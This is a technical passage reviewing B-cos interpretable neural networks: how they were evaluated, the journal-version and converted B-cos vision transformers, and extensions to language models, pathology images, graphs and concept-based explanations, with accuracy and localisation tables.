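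The inherent maps again did best on every B-cos model, with an area 1.99 times that of rollout on average. Rollout is more competitive here than in the grid game because most ImageNet photographs have one main subject, and a map that can't tell classes apart may still find it. The area was also 1.85 times that of the best post-hoc method on ordinary ViTs, which this time was last-layer attention. Böhle and colleagues advise caution about this second comparison because it may partly reflect how stable the two kinds of model are when pixels are removed.

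To reduce that problem, they used only the 250 images that each model classified correctly with the most confidence. They had noticed that models were more stable on such images, so this choice tested every model under favourable conditions. Hesse and colleagues object that it introduces selection bias, because these images may not represent the rest. The ranking might be worse on difficult images, where people would need an explanation more.

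Böhle and colleagues deleted pixels by setting all six colour channels to zero, which raises another question. In this encoding even black is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), so a pixel with six zeros has no colour and never occurs in a photograph. It also contributes nothing to W(x)x.

Setting deleted pixels to zero probably favours the inherent maps. Suppose a pixel contributes 0.02 to the class score. If W(x) stayed the same, setting the pixel to zero would lower the score by exactly 0.02, and the contribution map would rank every deletion correctly. Painting the pixel grey would leave it with some contribution of its own, and the map would no longer predict the change. W(x) does change with every deletion, so the good result still suggests that the matrix is stable enough for the map's ranking to remain useful. But the test covers only one kind of deletion. In the wafer study by Jia, Zhao and Li,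 the order of the methods reversed when blurring replaced zeros, and Böhle and colleagues didn't report a similar check.

Hesse and colleagues criticise deletion tests more generally. A model's confidence may fall because the deletion removed important content or because the damaged image looks strange. Their own test removes much of this ambiguity. They divided each image into 16 patches and trained the networks further on a mixture of intact images and images with one patch missing, so that a missing patch was no longer unfamiliar. They then deleted one patch at a time and calculated the rank correlation between the drop in the class score and the importance the explanation assigned to the patch. Because only the order of the patches counts, being more confident overall does not improve a model's result.

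The experiments included a B-cos ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but no B-cos transformer. Its inherent maps reached a correlation of 0.314, a modest lead over the best post-hoc method on an ordinary ResNet-50, a variant of Integrated Gradients, which reached 0.255. Input×Gradient reached only 0.07. The experiments also support the caution about stability. Deleting the most damaging patch in each image lowered the ordinary network's accuracy from 76.9% to 54.0% and the B-cos network's from 75.8% to 38.3%.

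A third network, BagNet-33, scored 0.797. It classifies small pieces of an image separately and averages the results, so deleting a patch removes that patch's evidence and leaves most of the rest unchanged. This design lowers accuracy, which was 68.4%. In a B-cos network, a region's contribution depends on what the other regions contain, which is probably why an exact account of the original score predicts the effect of a deletion much less well.

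## The journal version and the B-cos transformers that followed

In June 2023, five months after the first paper, Böhle and colleagues presented a second B-cos transformer in a paper later published in the journal IEEE TPAMI. Most of that paper concerns convolutional networks, and its transformers are much closer to ordinary ViTs than the January ones are. It repeats some passages from the January paper but neither cites that paper nor compares the two designs.

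The January paper's preprint page lists no journal or conference. In the abstract, Böhle and colleagues wrote that code would follow soon. Böhle, Singh and colleagues later released code and weights in *B-cos Networks v2*, including 16 ViTs, eight B-cos and eight ordinary, all of which belong to the journal paper.

| Part of the model | January 2023 | Journal paper |
|---|---|---|
| Tokeniser | First 13, 38 or 87 layers of a B-cos DenseNet-121, usually frozen | One layer on 16×16 patches, or a stem of four convolutional layers |
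| Queries and keys | Linear | Linear |
| Values | B-cos with MaxOut | Linear |
| Merging of the heads | B-cos with MaxOut | B-cos |
| Perceptrons | B-cos with MaxOut | B-cos |
| Normalisation | Only for queries and keys | Kept, without learned constants |
| Position | Attention prior | Vectors added to the tokens |
| Training | 100 epochs, usually only after the backbone | 90 epochs, whole model from scratch |

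Böhle and colleagues kept the queries, keys and values linear because this worked best in their experiments. They suggest that linear layers are more compatible with the softmax. That could explain the result for queries and keys, but the values never pass through the softmax.

The journal paper treats normalisation as another dynamic linear step. The token (1, 3) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so normalisation turns it into (−1, 1). Multiplying the token by a matrix with the rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) gives the same result. The token (2, 6) also becomes (−1, 1), but with a matrix half as large. The linear summary stays exact as long as the layer adds no learned constant, and Böhle and colleagues removed those constants. But doubling a token's length doesn't change the output, which violates the January condition that the length of a layer's output must affect the final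 score.

### What position vectors do to the explanation

The return of position vectors has a more direct cost. If p stands for the tokens computed from the pixels and e for the position vectors, a class score is now

score = W × (p + e) = W × p + W × e

The contribution map shows only the first term, so it is no longer complete. Suppose class A gets 1.6 from the pixels and 0.5 from the position vectors, while class B gets 1.9, all from the pixels. The model scores A higher, 2.1 to 1.9, but B's contribution map has the higher total, 1.9 to 1.6.

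Böhle and colleagues acknowledge the incompleteness. They report that position vectors did not harm the interpretability of their ViTs and call a design without them an interesting direction for future work, although the January attention prior was already such a design.

Their localisation scores don't show whether the missing term matters, because the pixel contributions could fall in the right place even if half the score came from elsewhere. A better test would compare the missing term with the gap between the two highest class scores. The journal paper includes this test for small convolutional networks that had kept their learned constants. The constants accounted for most of the gap with BatchNorm and InstanceNorm, two common kinds of normalisation, but were not decisive with LayerNorm. Böhle and colleagues therefore removed the constants from their convolutional networks, but they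 don't report the same test for the position vectors of their transformers.

A network with no constants can still produce an unreadable map. Some convolutional B-cos networks learned to use the edges of the image in place of constants. The edges added a large positive amount to the scores of all 1,000 classes, and the networks used the object to lower the scores of the wrong ones. The maps were exact, but they highlighted the image borders. Böhle and colleagues traced the problem to the loss function, which rewards ever lower scores for the wrong classes. They raised the target probability for each wrong class from zero to 1/1,000, which the network reaches when its output for that class is zero. Training then rewarded negative evidence less, and the maps focused on the objects.

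### Accuracy and localisation

The table gives the journal models' ImageNet accuracy, the difference from ordinary ViTs trained with the same recipe, and the localisation score, all in percent or percentage points.

| Size | Tokeniser | Accuracy | Difference | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | Patches | 60.0 | −10.3 | 69.8 |
| Small | Patches | 69.2 | −5.2 | 72.1 |
| Base | Patches | 74.4 | −0.9 | 74.6 |
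| Large | Patches | 75.1 | −0.7 | 74.0 |
| Tiny | Stem | 67.3 | −5.3 | 86.8 |
| Small | Stem | 74.5 | −1.2 | 87.4 |
| Base | Stem | 77.1 | +0.3 | 86.5 |
| Large | Stem | 77.8 | −0.1 | 87.3 |

The larger models are about as accurate as ordinary ViTs, but the Tiny ones are much less accurate. A likely reason is that the journal models lack the extra weights that MaxOut adds. The Tiny model on plain patches has 5.80 million weights, only slightly more than the 5.67 million of its ordinary counterpart. The January Tiny models also fell behind without MaxOut, but the January and journal designs differ in too many other ways to be sure that this is the cause.

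To measure localisation, Böhle and colleagues again put four images of different classes into a grid. They worried that such a grid is a more unusual input for a transformer than for a convolutional network, because every attention layer can mix all four images. They kept the images at full size, instead of shrinking the grid as they had in January, and moved the model across the grid in windows of 224 by 224 pixels, in steps of 112 pixels.

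This gives nine windows. Each of the four corner windows contains one image, so attention can't mix classes there. The other five contain parts of two or four images. Böhle and colleagues also smoothed the maps over areas of 15 by 15 pixels, which lets neighbouring positive and negative contributions partly cancel before the positive ones are counted. Both choices could raise the scores, so the journal version's scores of 70 to 87% can't be compared directly with the roughly 62% from January.

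The journal paper's comparison with other methods is more informative than the one in January. Attention rollout again scored at the chance level of 25%, but Integrated Gradients did better, reaching 55 to 58% on the B-cos transformers and 40 to 42% on the ordinary ones. The inherent maps outscored Integrated Gradients by 12 to 30 points on the same models.

The stem raised the score of the inherent maps by 12 to 17 points and barely changed the score of Integrated Gradients. Böhle and colleagues suggest that the first attention layers mix raw patches that look alike but belong to different objects, and that four convolutional layers are enough to distinguish more of them. Convolutional B-cos networks trained for 90 epochs still did about as well or better on a harder grid of nine images, scoring 86 to 93% where chance is 11%.

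### Converting trained transformers

The January paper lists three limits: the scale of the models and the training they require, the restriction to images, and explanations that cover only one image at a time. B-cos models require so much training because they normally have to learn from scratch, even if a good ordinary model already exists. *B-cosification* (2024), by Arya, Rao and colleagues including Böhle, shows how to convert the existing model instead.

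An ordinary network is already close to a B-cos network with B = 1 and added constants. One obstacle is that ordinary models take three colour channels and B-cos models take six. After the usual pixel normalisation, the channel 1−r is the negative of r, so Arya and colleagues split each first-layer weight into two halves with opposite signs. If a normalised red value is 1.5 and its weight is 0.4, the old contribution is 0.6. The new weights, 0.2 and −0.2, applied to 1.5 and −1.5, also give 0.6. At this point the model behaves exactly as before. They then set B to 2, deleted the constants and trained for another 90 epochs. They could keep GELU because its output is the input times a factor that depends on the input, which fits the dynamic linear form.

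The table shows the accuracy of their ViTs. The converted models trained for 90 epochs before conversion and 90 after, so the fairest comparison is with ordinary models trained for 180.

| Model | Ordinary, 90 epochs | Ordinary, 180 epochs | B-cos from scratch, 90 epochs | Converted | Converted, weights of length one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 70.3 | 72.1 | 60.0 | 69.3 | 68.5 |
| Small | 74.4 | 76.4 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 76.0 |
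| Base | 75.3 | 75.8 | 74.4 | 75.3 | 76.9 |
| Large | 75.8 | 75.7 | 75.1 | 75.5 | – |
| Tiny, stem | 72.6 | 74.8 | 67.3 | 72.3 | 73.2 |
| Small, stem | 75.7 | 76.9 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 78.0 |
| Base, stem | 76.8 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 78.3 |
| Large, stem | 77.9 | 77.6 | 77.8 | 77.1 | – |

Conversion helped the small models most. The Tiny and Small models on plain patches needed 10 epochs after conversion to match B-cos models trained from scratch for 90. The Large model needed 66, and the two largest models with a stem never matched their counterparts trained from scratch. The converted models' maps located objects about as well as the journal models' maps, and 33 to 47 points better than the linear summaries of the ordinary ViTs.

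With equal training, the ordinary ViTs were more accurate than the standard converted ones at every size, by 0.2 to 2.8 points. Arya and colleagues normally left the weights at their original lengths, but in a side experiment (last column) they rescaled them to length one, as in earlier B-cos networks. Three of the six rescaled models were each 1.1 points more accurate than ordinary ViTs trained for 180 epochs. The experiment measured only accuracy, not whether the maps were equally good.

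Böhle's explanation of why B-cos weights align with their inputs relied on weights of length one. Arya and colleagues point out that fixing the length has no effect when a normalisation layer follows, because normalisation cancels any change in scale. Their converted models had no limit on weight length and still produced well-localised maps.

The exponent B mattered much more. In a converted ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, localisation was 34% with B = 1, 84% with B = 1.5 and 88% with B = 2. Even without an upper limit, a larger B reduces the output of a badly aligned unit relative to a well-aligned one, which seems to be enough to produce alignment. The three January conditions therefore look like one way to obtain alignment rather than requirements for it.

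When Arya and colleagues kept the added constants in the same network, its localisation fell from 88% to 47%. Keeping them in a converted ResNet-50 made almost no difference. Whether such terms harm the maps seems to depend on the network, so the journal paper's finding that position vectors are harmless may not carry over to other transformers.

Conversion reduces the training that B-cos models need, but experiments with it have not yet shown that they work at a much larger scale. The largest transformers in these experiments have fewer than 180 million weights. Arya and colleagues also converted CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, but they used its ResNet-50 version, which is a convolutional network with attention only in its last layer. Without further training on the test classes, the better of their two versions averaged 47.2% on collections of natural images, compared with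 51.5% for the original CLIP.

### Language, tissue and graphs

In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) extended the approach from images to text. They converted the transformer language model BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. They removed every added constant and replaced all linear layers with B-cos transforms, including those for the queries, keys and values, which the journal ViTs had kept linear. They also removed the activation function before the final output and set B to 1.5. They combined the conversion with fine-tuning, which language models usually need for a task anyway. The explanation scores each word (or part of a word) by summing the contributions from its vector.

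The converted BERT lost about one point of accuracy in sorting news by topic and in detecting hate speech, and 4.2 points in judging film reviews. To test the explanations, Wang and colleagues built a text version of the grid pointing game. They joined passages from different classes and measured how much of the positive evidence for a class fell in that class's passage.

| Task | B-cos explanation | Best post-hoc method, same model | Best post-hoc method, ordinary BERT |
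|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 87.9 | 79.3 | 84.5 |
| Film reviews | 70.3 | 60.0 | 71.3 |
| Hate speech | 77.6 | 65.0 | 67.2 |

Attention scored exactly 50% on every task, for the same reason that rollout scores 25% on a grid of four images. Wang and colleagues describe the B-cos explanations as consistently more faithful than post-hoc ones. That is true when the methods are compared on the same model, but on film reviews a sampling method applied to the ordinary BERT did slightly better.

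In a second test, Wang and colleagues masked the words that each explanation ranked highest. Masking the words chosen by the B-cos explanation lowered the probability of the predicted class by an average of 60 to 75 points, compared with 45 to 70 for the best alternative on either model. They also report that people found the B-cos explanations easier to interpret. Their models classify text, so the results don't show whether the approach would work for models that generate text.

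*B-Cos Aligned Transformers Learn Human-Interpretable Features* (Tran and colleagues, 2023) introduced the B-cos Vision Transformer (BvT) for microscope images used in pathology. BvT replaces all the linear layers of a ViT with B-cos transforms. In a blinded study, medical experts clearly ranked BvT above the ordinary ViT.

This is evidence that the explanations suit the people who might use them, which the January paper had assessed only through example images. It is weaker evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model, because experts are likely to prefer a map that highlights the tissue they would examine themselves. If a model relied on a staining artefact, a faithful map would highlight the artefact, and experts might rank it low.

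Other researchers have applied B-cos layers to diffusion models, which generate images, and to graph networks. In *B-cos GNNs*, Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026) obtained exact contributions for each node with a small loss in accuracy.

### From pixels to concepts

A contribution map shows where the evidence is but not which feature the model used there. A map that highlights the front of a bus could reflect the bus's colour, wheels or windows. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by adding a layer of concepts to B-cos networks, both convolutional networks and ViTs.

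FaCT uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of patterns and describes each set of features with only a few of those patterns. The autoencoder is part of the model, whereas researchers usually apply one to a finished model from the outside. FaCT's autoencoder converts the features from one layer into concept activations and reconstructs the features from these. The remaining layers receive only the reconstruction, so every class score depends entirely on the concepts.

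Because the later layers are dynamic linear, the score is an exact sum:

class score = Σ (effective weight of concept k × activation of concept k)

If a wheel concept has an activation of 2 and an effective weight of 1.5, and a yellow concept has an activation of 1 and a weight of 0.2, they contribute 3 and 0.2 to a score of 3.2. In a real example from Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, the concept for yellow supplied 4.3% of the score for "school bus". The encoder has no added constants, so each concept activation can in turn be divided among the pixels. The two divisions together show how much a concept mattered and which part of the image activated it.

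All classes share the same concepts, so researchers can study a concept across many images and compare the evidence behind a mistake with the evidence for the right class. But the concepts have no names, so a person has to work out what each one represents from the images that activate it. This works only if a concept responds to similar things each time. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues measured this with features from DINOv2, a separate vision model. For each image, they averaged these features over the area that activated the concept, and calculated how similar the averages were across images. They subtracted the similarity obtained with random areas, so that a concept doesn't score well merely because all images have something in common. Their concepts were more consistent than those of earlier methods, and participants in a user study found them easier to interpret.

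The sums are exact for FaCT but not for the network it was built from, because the reconstruction only approximates the original features. In a ViT with added position vectors, the concept contributions would still add up to the class score, because the position vectors enter the model before the concept layer. But part of each concept's activation could come from those vectors rather than from any pixel in the image.
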